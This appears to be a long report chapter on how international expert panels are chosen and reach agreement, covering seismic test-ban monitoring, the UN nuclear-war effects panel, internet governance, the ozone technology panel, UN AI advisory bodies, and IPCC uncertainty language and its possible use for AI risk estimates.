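In July 1976 the forum now called the Conference on Disarmament created the Group of Scientific Experts and asked it to specify an international system for monitoring seismic events. The group had to decide which stations to use, how to send their data, and how data centres should process it. The conference did not ask the group to consider whether a test ban was desirable or how many inspections one would need. Any member state of the conference could send experts, and other states could ask to join. The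 Soviet Union missed the first session but took part within a year. The group chose its own chair and ran its own work, which protected it from some of the quarrels in the conference.

The members tested their ideas on earthquakes, which are politically neutral and happen every day. In their first large trial, in 1984, countries exchanged only short lists of measurements, such as the time and strength of each signal, mostly over weather services' channels. Two years later the Soviet Union proposed exchanging the full recordings, and in 1987 the group agreed to test this.

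The second trial collected 42 days of data in the spring of 1991 from 60 stations in 34 countries. Centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Washington each analysed the data and compared their results daily. In its progress report (Conference on Disarmament, 1991), the group said that the communications had worked very well, but that about half of the stations were in or near Europe and few were in Africa or South America. More than half of the reported signals could not be matched to any event. Only about 40 per cent of the events in the final lists had been reported by all four centres, and the lists generally came out a day or two late.

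This disagreement was more useful than the one in 1959, when Soviet scientists disputed measurements that the Americans had made on their own, with seismometers the Soviets did not accept. In 1991 analysts in Moscow and Washington had access to the same recordings and followed procedures they had written together. When their lists differed, they could look for the reason without having to accuse each other of bias.

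The group also long avoided the most sensitive part of its subject. Its full name referred to measures to "detect and identify" seismic events, but after 15 years its members had agreed on how to record and locate tremors and not on how to identify their sources. The group acknowledged in its 1991 report that it had not yet addressed identification, which governments would need to tell whether a tremor was a bomb and so catch a violation.

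The third trial began in January 1995 with a single prototype data centre in Arlington, Virginia, and more than 50 countries eventually took part. Governments were already negotiating a comprehensive test-ban treaty when it began. At the end of 1995 their draft still contained more than 1,200 pairs of brackets around disputed wording, according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group. Yet they had largely agreed on the monitoring system, including where to put the stations.

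Much of the group's work went directly into the treaty. The third trial had used one set of stations that sent data continuously and a second set that helped when needed. The treaty's seismic network has the same design, with 50 primary and 120 auxiliary stations. The prototype centre ran until 2000 and passed its software to the treaty's data centre in Vienna. Many of the group's members joined the new organisation or represented their governments there. The treaty also keeps the group's separation of measurement from judgement. Ringdal, Mykkeltveit and Kværna explain in *NORSAR and the Nuclear Test Ban* that the organisation supplies the data and each member state decides for itself whether a suspicious event was a violation.

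Former members wrote much of this history, and they emphasise the group's contribution. The group did not create the political conditions for a treaty. Ringdal and colleagues themselves say that negotiators took advantage of a "window of political opportunity" that opened after the Cold War. But the group had a tested design ready by then, whereas the negotiators of 1958 had only a sketch. Governments probably could not have developed and tested a global network during two and a half years of talks.

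Agreement on measurement was not enough to bring the treaty into force. The General Assembly adopted it in September 1996 by 158 votes to 3, but it cannot take effect until 44 named countries have ratified it, and some of them still have not. The monitoring system has nevertheless detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests between 2006 and 2017. A later section discusses whether the treaty has changed what other governments do. Brazil and Norway have since proposed a similar group on verifying nuclear disarmament, according to VCDNP's *A Group of Scientific and Technical Experts on Nuclear Disarmament Verification*. The group would develop methods without designing a system for any particular treaty.

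### The effects of a nuclear war

The UN's current nuclear panel has a much broader question. In December 2024 the General Assembly asked for a study of the physical effects and social consequences of a nuclear war, from the local to the planetary scale and from the first days to decades later. On its page *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, the UN disarmament office (UNODA) lists seven fields of research, including radiation, climate, medicine, farming and economics. The panel must present its main conclusions and identify gaps in the research. Its listed tasks do not include advice on nuclear policy.

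These are questions of fact, but nobody can run a trial like those of 1984 and 1991. Estimates depend on assumptions about how many weapons are used, what they hit and how much smoke the fires send into the upper atmosphere. The members may find it easier to agree on the effects of several specified wars than on a general forecast.

Some nuclear powers objected to the study itself. In the Assembly's committee vote, 144 states supported it, including China, while Russia, France and Britain voted against it and the United States abstained (Diaz-Maurin, *UN to conduct new study of the broad impacts of nuclear war*, 2024). The full Assembly then approved it by 136 votes to 3, with 29 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Nuclear war effects and scientific research*, 2024).

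Britain did not dispute the science. A Foreign Office spokesperson said that a nuclear war would plainly be devastating and "We don't need an independent scientific panel to tell us that", according to BritCham Singapore's *UK says it voted against UN nuclear war panel*. The spokesperson added that the resolution did nothing for the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. Knowing that a war would be devastating is a poor argument against research, because the word could describe both the loss of several cities and a worldwide famine, and governments would need to prepare for these very differently. The UN's last broad study of the subject dates from 1988. But the British reply shows that a government can accept a panel's likely answer in advance and see no reason to change its policy.

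The Secretary-General appointed the 21 members in July 2025 from government nominations and a public call. They serve in a personal capacity, so a professor from the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine can take part even though Britain voted no. The United Nations' *Secretary-General Announces Members of Independent Scientific Panel on Effects of Nuclear War* also lists scientists from the Los Alamos laboratory in the United States and the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which both work on nuclear weapons. Masao Tomonaga, a doctor who survived the bombing of Nagasaki, is a deputy chair. At the first meeting, in September 2025, he told reporters that a world without nuclear weapons was impossible unless countries gave up nuclear deterrence, according to The Nation Thailand's *UN Nuclear war panel launched with Hibakusha as deputy chair* (2025). This is a widely shared view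 about policy, and governments that rely on deterrence could use it to question the panel's neutrality.

The panel held a public consultation at UN headquarters on 30 April 2026, during a review conference on the non-proliferation treaty. Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II* (2026) says that participants discussed how the panel's findings might help future disarmament talks, and that civil society groups asked for regular contact with its members. The UN scheduled another session in Geneva for September. The panel's assessment was still in progress in early November, according to *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) by Pugwash, an organisation that has brought scientists together on nuclear dangers since the Cold War. The panel is due to report to the General Assembly in 2027.

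## Choosing the members: panels that seat companies and civil society

The nuclear war panel includes scientists from weapons laboratories and a doctor who survived Nagasaki. Each knows things the others don't, and a sceptical government could call any of them biased. Whoever picks a UN panel makes many such choices, and they get harder when some candidates work for companies whose products the panel will discuss.

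Selectors usually try to balance region, gender and discipline. On a multistakeholder body they also balance sector, meaning government, business and civil society, and sometimes count academics and engineers separately. The UN has five regional groups, so a panel with one man and one woman from each region for each of three sectors would need 30 members, even before balancing disciplines. In practice selectors balance each category on its own and look for people who fit several. A panel can then be balanced in each category and still draw most of its company members from rich countries and most of its campaigners from poor ones.

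Poorer countries care about regional balance partly because they have had little role in AI talks outside the UN. In 2024 the High-Level Advisory Body on AI examined seven non-UN AI initiatives and found that 118 countries had joined none of them, according to the United Nations. Those 118 included 48 of the 54 countries in the African group. Every country in the Western group had joined at least one initiative.

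Who nominates the members can matter as much as the balance among them. A government's nominee may know what that government would accept, but may also feel obliged to defend it. An open call brings in people no ministry would have thought of, though an official, usually the Secretary-General, still draws up the shortlist. Some bodies give each sector a fixed number of seats. A 2010 group on improving the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly UN meeting, had 42 seats, with 22 for member states and five each for civil society, business, academia and the technical community, and intergovernmental organisations, according to UNCTAD (2010). Fixed seats make it hard to leave out a sector, but they also encourage members to speak for their own.

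### Forty people and the internet's master list

At a UN summit on the information society in Geneva in December 2003, governments argued over who should run the internet. A non-profit company in California, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), managed its names and addresses, but the US government had to authorise any change to the root zone file, the master list of top-level domains such as .com and .fr. Some governments wanted the UN to have a role, and others wanted to keep the private sector in the lead. The engineers who ran the internet were not in the room. The governments could agree only to ask the Secretary-General to set up a working group.

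More than 250 people attended consultations in September 2004 on the membership of the UN Working Group on Internet Governance. Markus Kummer, who ran the group's secretariat, recalls in the UN ICT Task Force's *Reforming Internet Governance* (2005) that it needed at least 40 members to look balanced. His colleague Frank March thought 40 "perhaps larger than prudence would have dictated". The selectors did not aim for equal numbers of men and women because of the shortage of women in the industry. In November the Secretary-General appointed 40 people from government, business and civil society, who served as individuals and on equal terms.

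Some members did not fit neatly under one sector label. Alejandro Pisanty ran computing services at a Mexican university and was also vice-chairman of ICANN's board. Carlos Afonso worked for a Brazilian non-profit and sat on Brazil's national internet committee. The membership list in the preliminary report (Working Group on Internet Governance, 2005) includes officials from Saudi Arabia, China, Iran, Cuba, Russia and Britain, but the US government, whose power was the main issue in dispute, had no official in the group.

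Nitin Desai, the chairman, thought the academics made a crucial difference because they were used to treating every debater with respect, although they also made every conversation longer. Members who knew the technology helped by going through each step in changing the root zone file and finding that the argument was about only one of them, the authorisation. Desai noticed that once members agreed on how something worked, they often stopped disagreeing about how it should work.

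Outside specialists were less impressed. The group published 21 draft papers in February 2005, and many of the early comments criticised the quality of some of them and complained that the group was repeating work experts had already done. Stakeholder bodies are often accused of diluting expertise, and the criticism of these papers may well have been fair. March replied that the papers were meant to give members a common understanding of the issues. That was a benefit, but it took time. The group had seven months and did not start discussing recommendations until April.

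The group also needed most of that time to define internet governance. Some members wanted the definition to say what internet governance ought to be, and others what it was. They tried and failed to write one that did both. In April they realised that the summit's principles would appear in the introduction anyway, so the definition only had to describe existing governance. In the final report, the Working Group on Internet Governance (2005) defined internet governance as the work of governments, business and civil society, "in their respective roles", in developing and applying the shared rules and procedures that shape the internet. Each side could keep its own view of what those roles were. But the definition settled that governance was not a job for governments alone, and the members made clear that it covered more than names and addresses.

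Governments endorsed the definition at the second summit, in Tunis in November 2005. When former members met for the twentieth anniversary, several said it had lasted well. But the session's organisers acknowledged that not everyone had embraced it or used it consistently, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *IGF 2025 Day 0 Event #79 WGIG+20* (2025).

The group also agreed to propose a forum where governments, companies and civil society could talk as equals. It agreed that no single government should have a pre-eminent role, but could not agree on who should replace the United States. In June, at a meeting outside Geneva, the members working on oversight split into four teams, and each team wrote its own model.

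| Model | Who would oversee names and addresses | Place of business and civil society |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A Global Internet Council of governments, anchored in the UN, which would take over the US Commerce Department's role | Advisers to the council |
| 2 | No new body, though ICANN's committee of governments might gain a larger role | Equal partners in the new forum, which would coordinate |
| 3 | An International Internet Council led by governments | Advisers to the council |
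| 4 | A government-led policy council, which would appoint a committee to oversee a reformed ICANN | Observers on the council; business would lead ICANN, and all would be equals in a separate forum |

The full group printed all four models without debating them further. Desai called them "four equally beautiful brides". He reasoned that if the group offered only one model, governments that disliked it might reject the rest of the report too. He was probably right, but printing all four also meant that no team had to defend its model against the other three. Three of the four models put governments in charge, even though companies and campaigners had equal standing in the group.

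In Tunis, governments created the Internet Governance Forum but left the US role unchanged. The US government gave up that role only in 2016. Most inside accounts come from participants, who remember the experience fondly. Still, it is hard to see how a group with no US government member could have settled what Washington should give up.

### A smaller and more famous panel

In July 2018 Secretary-General Guterres appointed the High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation to advise on how governments, companies and others could work together on digital technology. It had 20 members, half as many as the internet group, and most were better known. Melinda Gates and Jack Ma, a founder of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, co-chaired it. Other members included several ministers, the economist Jean Tirole and Vint Cerf, a Google executive who had helped design the internet's basic protocols.

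The members reported in June 2019. They agreed on broad aims, such as affordable access to digital networks for every adult by 2030, and on the principle that people should not delegate life-and-death decisions to machines. They offered three designs for overseeing digital cooperation. The first was a stronger Internet Governance Forum. The second relied on loose networks of experts, much like the groups that write the internet's technical standards. The third would treat parts of the digital world as a commons, as governments treat the high seas or outer space. The panel asked the Secretary-General to consult on the three designs.

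So a smaller group with more famous members stalled at much the same point. Members of both bodies could agree on goals and on the need to keep talking, but neither body could bind the governments and companies that would have to give up control. A member who made a concession on control would have got nothing in return.

### Why the ozone treaty needed engineers

Company employees have a better claim to a seat when the question is whether something works. Under the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to limit chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, including the CFCs then common in refrigerators, foams and aerosol cans. They needed to know which uses had substitutes, how soon those substitutes would be available and what they would cost. Atmospheric scientists couldn't answer these questions, but engineers at the companies that made or used the chemicals often could. The treaty's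 Technology and Economic Assessment Panel and its specialist committees therefore recruited many of these engineers, alongside officials, academics and consultants.

Electronics factories, for example, used a CFC to clean circuit boards after soldering. Engineers from electronics companies tested water-based cleaners and found ways to solder that left so little residue that the boards didn't need cleaning. Companies that bought the solvent had more reason to look for these alternatives than companies that sold it. An engineer from a rival factory that had already switched could also easily tell whether a factory manager was right that nothing else worked, which an academic would have found hard to judge.

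Industry knowledge helped here because companies could gain from finding substitutes. Du Pont, the largest CFC producer, had scaled back its search for them in the early 1980s, when regulation looked unlikely. After 1987, cuts were coming regardless of what the engineers wrote, and a company that found a substitute early could save money or sell it. CFC makers, substitute makers and their customers also had different interests, so they could check each other's claims.

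Members still had many conflicts of interest. A member whose employer sold one substitute could find fault with another, and a member whose employer wanted an exemption could exaggerate the difficulty of switching. Under the terms of reference that governments adopted for the panel in 2012, members serve as individuals and take no instructions from governments or companies, whoever nominated them. They must disclose their interests in the chemicals and the alternatives, including any company funding for their work on the panel, and may have to stay out of discussions where they have a conflict. Reports are meant to reflect minority views, and about half of the members should come from developing countries.

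Disclosure works best against bias in one person or company, and is less useful when nearly everyone on a committee comes from the same trade and shares its assumptions. Methyl bromide, a fumigant growers used to kill soil pests, was a harder case than circuit boards because whether a substitute worked depended on the crop, the soil and the climate, and much of the evidence came from growers who wanted exemptions.

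The panel's job was also narrower than that of the digital groups. Its members judged which substitutes were technically and economically feasible and assessed requests for exemptions, but they did not recommend policy. Governments set the deadlines, granted the exemptions and decided how much to pay poorer countries to switch.

### Company seats on the AI advisory body

The idea of a UN advisory body on AI came from Secretary-General Guterres's 2020 plan to follow up the digital cooperation panel. He appointed the High-Level Advisory Body's 39 initial members in October 2023, after a call for nominations. One co-chair, Carme Artigas, was a Spanish government official, and the other, James Manyika, was a senior Google executive. Other members worked for Microsoft, OpenAI and Sony. The members described themselves in their interim report as diverse in geography, gender, discipline and age.

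The AI panel's members worked quickly. According to the United Nations, by December 2023 they broadly agreed that the world had a "global governance deficit" on AI and that the UN had a role in fixing it. Because the UN had appointed them, they were unlikely to conclude that it had no role. They planned to finish by August 2024 and published their final report that September.

In May 2024 the body also surveyed outside experts on AI risks, and about 350 replied. Roughly seven in ten were concerned or very concerned that harms from AI would become substantially more serious or widespread within 18 months. A survey can include far more people than a panel, and its respondents don't have to agree on wording. But these experts came largely from the UN's own networks, so the results can't be taken to represent the whole field.

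The members recommended a scientific panel, a policy dialogue twice a year, an exchange for technical standards, a network to train people in poorer countries, a global fund, a framework for sharing data and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. Governments later created the scientific panel and a yearly dialogue. The members did not recommend an international AI agency with powers to monitor and enforce rules, but left governments to consider one if the risks grew.

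The members described their agreement on all this as a "majority consensus" and as "broad, but not unilateral", by which they presumably meant not unanimous.

Critics of company seats fear that firms will use the seats to protect themselves. The advisory body's text only partly supports this fear. Its members, including a Google executive, agreed that the concentration of decision-making in the AI industry "cannot be justified" and that markets alone should not determine how people use AI. Companies do not usually volunteer such statements, but these placed no burden on them. Sharing information about serious AI incidents might burden them, and the members proposed that it be voluntary. Nobody outside the body can tell whether company members asked for this. Governments, which would have done much of the sharing, had their own reasons to favor a voluntary system.

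Defenders of company seats answer that outsiders lack the facts, and on AI they have a strong case. The advisory body wanted a scientific panel partly to reduce the gap in knowledge between companies with expensive AI laboratories and everyone else. But appointing a company's employee doesn't give the panel access to the company's data, because an employee who serves as an individual can't promise that the employer will release anything and usually has a duty to keep its secrets. On the ozone panel, other firms could try a substitute in their own factories. Outside researchers can test an AI model once they have access to it, but they usually can't see how the company trained it or what the company found in its own tests.

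Company employees therefore seem most useful when a panel asks a technical question whose answer rivals or customers can check. They are a greater risk when the whole industry wants the same answer, as it may on whether to regulate AI at all. A panel can also question companies without giving them a vote on the text. The internet group came close to this by letting anyone comment on drafts in open consultations, although it also gave seats to business.

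Selectors can at least ask candidates to declare their interests. The April 2025 draft rules for the UN AI panel required candidates to disclose financial, professional and personal interests. In ARTICLE 19's *Joint Letter on the AI Panel and Global Dialogue Modalities Resolution* (2025), campaigners welcomed this requirement but found the draft as a whole too vague.

### Presidents and chief executives

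The newest UN-backed group on AI has taken company membership much further. In July 2026 the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) launched the AI for Good Global Commission, co-chaired by President Paul Kagame of Rwanda and Marc Benioff, head of the software company Salesforce. It had 44 commissioners, according to Daily Excelsior's *ITU-backed AI for Good Global Commission names Mukesh Ambani, Sunil Mittal* (2026). They included the presidents of Estonia and Iceland, ministers from Nigeria, Singapore and elsewhere, the heads of UN agencies, and executives from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the Chinese company ZTE. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) pointed out that the US and Chinese governments had no seats.

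Within days, more than 45 organisations and experts objected to the "apparent absence of meaningful civil society and academic representation" on the commission in ECNL's *Open Letter to ITU Secretary-General Doreen Bogdan-Martin* (2026). The signatories included the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Committee to Protect Journalists and digital rights groups from Africa, Asia and Latin America. They reminded the ITU that it had helped carry on the tradition of the 2003 and 2005 summits, in which civil society had a recognised place. They asked for seats on the commission, a regular way to contribute to its work, and an explanation from the ITU of how the commission fitted in with the UN AI panel.

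Sonia Livingstone, a professor at the London School of Economics who signed the letter, told Stokel-Walker that groups working with marginalised people are often the quickest to hear from people harmed by AI. That is a reason to seat these groups for their knowledge as well as for fairness. A local organisation may be the first to find out that a product has harmed someone, even if a chief executive may know more about what the product can do. Campaigners have biases too, since many depend on donors and on public concern about their causes. A panel could reasonably ask them for the same disclosures it asks of engineers.

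The commission's defenders could reply that its job is to get things done, not to assess evidence. It plans to issue calls to action and arrange joint commitments by governments and companies, which only people with money and authority can make. Its model, the ITU and UNESCO's Broadband Commission, gives limited encouragement. Over 15 years that body made more than 70 policy recommendations and helped to start a project to connect schools, but it missed several of its more ambitious targets, according to Munga (2026), in *Another Commission for Global AI Governance. How Can It Deliver for Africa?*

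The new AI for Good Global Commission has also set itself questions that call for judgement. One, in its *Strategic Overview*, is how the concentration of computing power and data affects AI's development. Nvidia sells most of the specialised chips for AI, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent out much of the computing power. Their executives know the subject well but have a great deal to lose from some of the answers. On the ozone panel, customers and competitors could challenge a company's account. On this commission, academics and civil society groups would be the obvious people to do so.

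Even a seat on a panel would give such groups more than they get in some UN negotiations. In the cyber talks, for instance, a single state could veto an organisation's attendance. The AI for Good Global Commission listed civil society among the sources of its leaders on one version of its website. On another, apparently later version, it left civil society out of the list and promised that new commissioners would bring a wider range of perspectives.

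## Weighing the evidence: how climate scientists reach and word a shared finding

Even a well-balanced panel has to turn many studies into sentences that all its members can defend. The IPCC does this on a very large scale and under detailed written rules. Its scientists weigh the evidence in the long chapters behind the summaries that governments approve.

### From outline to final draft

An assessment begins with a scoping meeting, where experts draft an outline. Governments then decide whether to go ahead and, if so, agree on the scope, schedule and budget. Under the procedures in IPCC (2013), governments and observer organisations next nominate authors, and the IPCC's elected scientific leaders choose among them. Each chapter team should cover a range of scientific views, mix newcomers with veterans and include at least one author from a developing country. For the seventh assessment,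 now under way, the leaders chose 664 people from 3,771 nominees (IPCC 2025).

The authors give priority to peer-reviewed work but may use reports from governments, companies and research institutes after checking their quality themselves. Newspapers are generally not acceptable sources, and blogs never are. Where credible studies conflict, the authors must set out the competing views.

Outside experts comment on the first draft, and experts and governments comment on the second. Each government sends a single combined set of comments. Two to four review editors, who write none of the chapter, check that the authors have properly considered every substantive comment and that real controversies appear in the text. When the report is finished, the IPCC publishes the drafts, the comments and the authors' replies.

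The sixth assessment, the latest completed, had three main volumes. The IPCC's *Sixth Assessment Report Fact Sheet* (2021) gives the counts for the volume on physical science. IPCC (2022) gives those for impacts, and IPCC (2022) gives those for cutting emissions.

| Volume | Authors and review editors | Works cited | Review comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical science (2021) | 234 | Over 14,000 | 78,007 |
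| Impacts and adaptation (2022) | 270 | Over 34,000 | Over 62,000 |
| Cutting emissions (2022) | 278 | Over 18,000 | Over 59,000 |

According to the IPCC, 1,891 experts and 47 governments sent comments on the physical science volume. The volume had 198 main authors, not counting review editors, and received almost 400 comments for each of them. The authors are volunteers, and most also have university or laboratory jobs. A review this wide is likely to catch most mistakes, but an author with hundreds of comments to answer may not spend enough time on an important one.

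### A wrong date for the Himalayan glaciers

That happened in the 2007 volume on impacts. A paragraph on the Himalayas rated the likelihood of the glaciers disappearing by 2035 as very high if the Earth kept warming at the current rate. The date had no scientific basis. It came from a report by the conservation group WWF, which had relied on a 1999 magazine article about one glaciologist's views. Reviewers, including the Japanese government, had queried the passage, but the date stayed in. The IPCC admitted the mistake in January 2010.

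The mistake appeared in one paragraph of a volume of more than 900 pages and not in the summary. But it exaggerated the danger, so opponents of climate policy used it to question the rest of the report. In March 2010 Ban Ki-moon, then UN Secretary-General, and the IPCC's chair asked the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, to review how the IPCC worked.

The council published its report that August. It judged the process successful overall but wanted review editors to have more authority, so that authors could not dismiss serious comments. It also asked for clearer rules on sources that had not been peer-reviewed and for a conflict-of-interest policy, which the IPCC lacked. It found that some authors had expressed high confidence in statements supported by little evidence.

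The IPCC adopted many of these recommendations within two years. It now checks nominated authors for conflicts of interest, and in November 2011 it revised its procedures for reviewing drafts (IPCC, 2011). Anyone can report a suspected error. If the chapter's authors deny it, scientists who did not write the chapter review the claim. If the two sides still cannot agree, the IPCC can publish a notice that the passage is contested. The procedure covers only mistakes that the authors could have avoided at the time, so nobody can use it to add later research.

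### Fixed words for uncertainty

The council's advice on uncertainty affected far more of the text. In 2007 each of the three working groups, which write the three volumes, expressed doubt in its own way. According to O'Reilly's *Uncertainty*, the council recommended that all of them state how much evidence there was and how far experts agreed. The IPCC issued common guidance in 2010 and was still using it for the sixth assessment.

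The guidance has two scales, the first of which measures confidence. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency, and rate agreement as low, medium or high. They use both ratings to judge their confidence in a finding, from very low to very high. Confidence is not a probability, so a team could have high confidence that a coin is fair and still give heads only a 50 per cent chance.

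The second scale gives likelihood, and authors use it when they can put a number on the probability.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The bands overlap, so anything "very likely" is also "likely". A finding that is only "likely" may have up to a one-in-three chance of being wrong.

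One finding in the 2021 volume shows how authors use the scales. They assessed whether land would keep warming faster than the ocean surface. Since the late nineteenth century, land had warmed by about 1.6°C and the ocean surface by about 0.9°C. Climate models project that the difference will continue, and physics helps to explain it, because the ocean loses more heat through evaporation. Measurements, models and theory all supported this conclusion, so the evidence was robust and agreement was high. The authors could therefore estimate a probability, and they called it "virtually certain" that land would keep warming more.

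They were less sure how much more, estimating 1.4 to 1.7 times as much and calling that range only "likely". When governments met to approve the summary, the German delegate asked why the main claim was not simply a statement of fact. The authors replied that natural swings in the climate could hide the difference for a while, especially if the world warmed only a little, and they kept "virtually certain".

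Dethier (2023), in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, points out that IPCC authors use the same likelihood words whether they calculate a probability with frequentist or Bayesian statistics. Frequentist methods measure how often a procedure would give the right answer if repeated many times, while Bayesian methods measure how strongly someone should believe a claim, given the evidence and what they believed before. Dethier concludes that "likely" means only that the evidence fits the claim to a certain degree, by whichever method the authors used. If so, multiplying two of these probabilities may not give the chance that both findings are true.

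O'Reilly argues that the scales also make hard-to-grade research, such as a detailed study of one community or the knowledge of Indigenous peoples, less likely to become a key finding. Yet a government that wants people to leave a flood plain may need that sort of research more than it needs extra precision in rainfall estimates.

### How readers misread the words

Fixed words help only if readers know what they mean. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty*, tested whether readers do, using 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois. The volunteers read 13 sentences from the 2007 report, a few of them slightly altered. For each sentence, they gave their best guess at the probability the authors meant, and the lowest and highest values they thought the authors could have meant.

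One of the four groups of volunteers had no guidance, and another could open the IPCC's table of definitions at any time. The third saw the IPCC's own numerical range next to each term, and the fourth saw a narrower range.

Of the 65 people without guidance, only 3 per cent gave a range for "very likely" that lay entirely within the IPCC's band of 90 per cent and above. Among those given the table, 6 per cent did. For "likely", the figures were 8 per cent without the table and 16 per cent with it. People's best guesses were usually too close to 50 per cent, so strong findings seemed weaker than intended and remote possibilities seemed more likely.

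The experiment may exaggerate how badly people misread ordinary IPCC prose. Its scoring was strict, so an answer of 85 to 95 per cent for "very likely" counted as only partly consistent with the definition, and about two-thirds of the answers for that term were scored this way. Some of the sentences were also confusing, such as one calling it very unlikely that heatwaves would *not* become more frequent.

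But the error towards 50 per cent appeared again in a much larger study. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples of the public in 17 languages, with the same pattern in every sample. FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* reports that about 27 per cent of people read the terms as the IPCC intended, and 40 per cent did when numbers appeared alongside. The numbers also brought readings in different languages closer together, which is especially useful to the UN because it works in six official languages.

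Budescu recommends printing a range beside every likelihood term and letting authors narrow it when the evidence allows, for example "likely (65–75%)". This would take almost no extra work. Budescu would also redefine the terms to match ordinary usage. The researchers worked out new bands from the American answers and tested them on the Australian and British ones. About 40 per cent of the answers fitted the new bands, against 26 per cent for the IPCC's. But under the new definitions, "very likely" would no longer mean what it meant in earlier reports, so readers could not easily tell whether the science had become more certain.

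The participants were members of the public. Diplomats who negotiate over these terms probably know the definitions better, but ministers, journalists and voters may not.

### Does consensus understate risk?

Clear wording does not make up for leaving a danger out of an estimate. In 2007 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. This range excluded any future rapid change in how ice sheets flow into the sea, which was the subject of James Hansen's complaint. The lower maximum therefore did not necessarily mean that the outlook had improved since the IPCC's 2001 report, which gave a range of 9 to 88 centimetres by 2100.

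An ice sheet shrinks when its surface melts or when its glaciers slide faster into the ocean. In 2002 Larsen B, an Antarctic ice shelf larger than Luxembourg, broke up within weeks, and the glaciers behind it sped up. The models of the time could not reproduce this. IPCC scientists agreed that the models were missing something important, but not on how much it would add to sea levels. They left it out of their projected range and said so. They wrote that faster ice flow might add 10 to 20 centimetres to the upper figures, but that they could not rule out more and knew too little to give an upper limit.

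A careful reader could find all of this, but many others would have taken 59 centimetres as the worst case. To see why this matters, suppose a city has a 95 per cent chance of $1 billion in flood damage and a 5 per cent chance of $40 billion. Its expected loss is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 40, or $2.95 billion, about two-thirds of it from the unlikely case. If experts leave out that case because they cannot agree on it, the city will plan for less than a third of its expected loss.

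The climate scientist Michael Oppenheimer and three colleagues made the general argument in *Science* in 2007. As Bommasani summarises it, consensus favours numerical estimates of expected outcomes, because experts can agree on those, and so may play down more extreme possibilities. Oppenheimer and his colleagues accepted that consensus had been valuable in establishing that people were changing the climate, but thought that once this was settled, it had become more important to explore the uncertainty fully.

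In 2013 the historian Keynyn Brysse, with Oppenheimer, O'Reilly and Naomi Oreskes, proposed another cause, which they called "erring on the side of least drama". They argued that scientists value restraint and try not to seem emotional, so they ask for stronger evidence for alarming claims than for mild ones. They found that, in earlier predictions, scientists had underestimated several important effects of warming, including sea level rise. If they are right, changing the decision rule will not be enough, because a panel that votes, or a scientist writing alone, could be too cautious in the same way.

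The evidence for a general bias is mixed. From 1993 to 2006 the sea rose by about 3.3 millimetres a year, compared with the IPCC's 2001 central projection of less than 2. But 14 years is a short record, and global temperatures over the period stayed within the projected range. The glacier date exaggerated the danger, although the error came from careless sourcing and not from a search for consensus. The charge is most convincing where scientists understand a process poorly and the worst outcomes depend on it, as with ice sheets.

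The IPCC's defenders can point out that it changed its practice. Its 2010 guidance encouraged authors to describe the whole range of possible outcomes, including unlikely extremes. The 2021 volume gave a "likely" sea-level rise of 63 to 101 centimetres by 2100 if emissions were very high. It added that a rise approaching two metres could not be ruled out, but marked that figure as low confidence, so the authors could mention it without agreeing on how probable it was.

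### What would carry over to AI

Some researchers want to adapt these methods to AI. Bommasani proposes that NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, set up a standing group to seek scientific agreement on questions that matter for policy. The conference would also hold debates and survey its researchers. Bommasani suggests starting with technical questions, such as which tests of AI systems are reliable and whether the computing power used to train a system is a good guide to how dangerous it might be. Scientists could make progress on both without first agreeing whether governments should regulate AI. Bommasani acknowledges that the conference's heavy dependence on AI industry money is a weakness.

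The IPCC's confidence scale would transfer easily to AI. Experts could describe a danger while saying that the evidence for it was limited and that they disagreed about it. They would often need to do this because, as Bommasani notes, AI experts disagree most about the extreme risks. A report confined to points of agreement would therefore repeat the omission of 2007 on a larger scale.

The rules on sources would be harder to copy. Much of the evidence on AI comes out first in company reports and in papers without peer review. The International AI Safety Report, a separate review that Yoshua Bengio also leads, does not require its sources to be peer reviewed. It judges them by their originality, their influence and how open they are about their methods and limits. A panel that waited for peer review would often be describing AI systems that developers had already replaced. But without peer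 review, the panel's own authors have to catch errors like the glacier date.

The likelihood scale would be harder still. Insurers can check a model of flood risk against records of past floods, but nobody has records of the catastrophes that AI risk models are meant to predict. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on the best current methods. Most tests show whether an AI system can do something, not how often someone will use it to cause harm.

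The models also tend to assume that the steps in an attack succeed or fail independently. Suppose an attacker needs an AI system both to write malicious software and to hide it, and each step has a 50 per cent chance of success. The attack succeeds 25 per cent of the time if the steps are independent, but 50 per cent of the time if a system good enough for one step is always good enough for the other. Jackson and colleagues think the second assumption is closer to the truth, because AI abilities tend to improve together. Modelling these links properly takes a lot of data, since five variables have 10 possible pairings and ten variables have 45.

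Jackson and colleagues suggest borrowing another practice from climate science, running several models built on different assumptions and comparing the results. Two models might give different estimates of the yearly damage from AI-assisted cyberattacks but show that the same defence would reduce it most. That could be enough for a government choosing between defences. But similar results mean little if the models all rely on the same few tests or the same experts. The researchers raise a similar worry about replacing human experts with AI systems, which would be estimating the dangers of systems like themselves.

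AI estimates would also need much more frequent revision. The IPCC's correction procedure excludes new research, which is reasonable when the next assessment will take it into account, but an AI estimate could be out of date within months. Some evidence may also become impossible to collect. To measure how much AI helps attackers, researchers need to know what attackers can do without it. Jackson and colleagues expect such comparisons to depend on controlled trials with volunteers as more attackers use AI.

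## Government approval: the line-by-line summary

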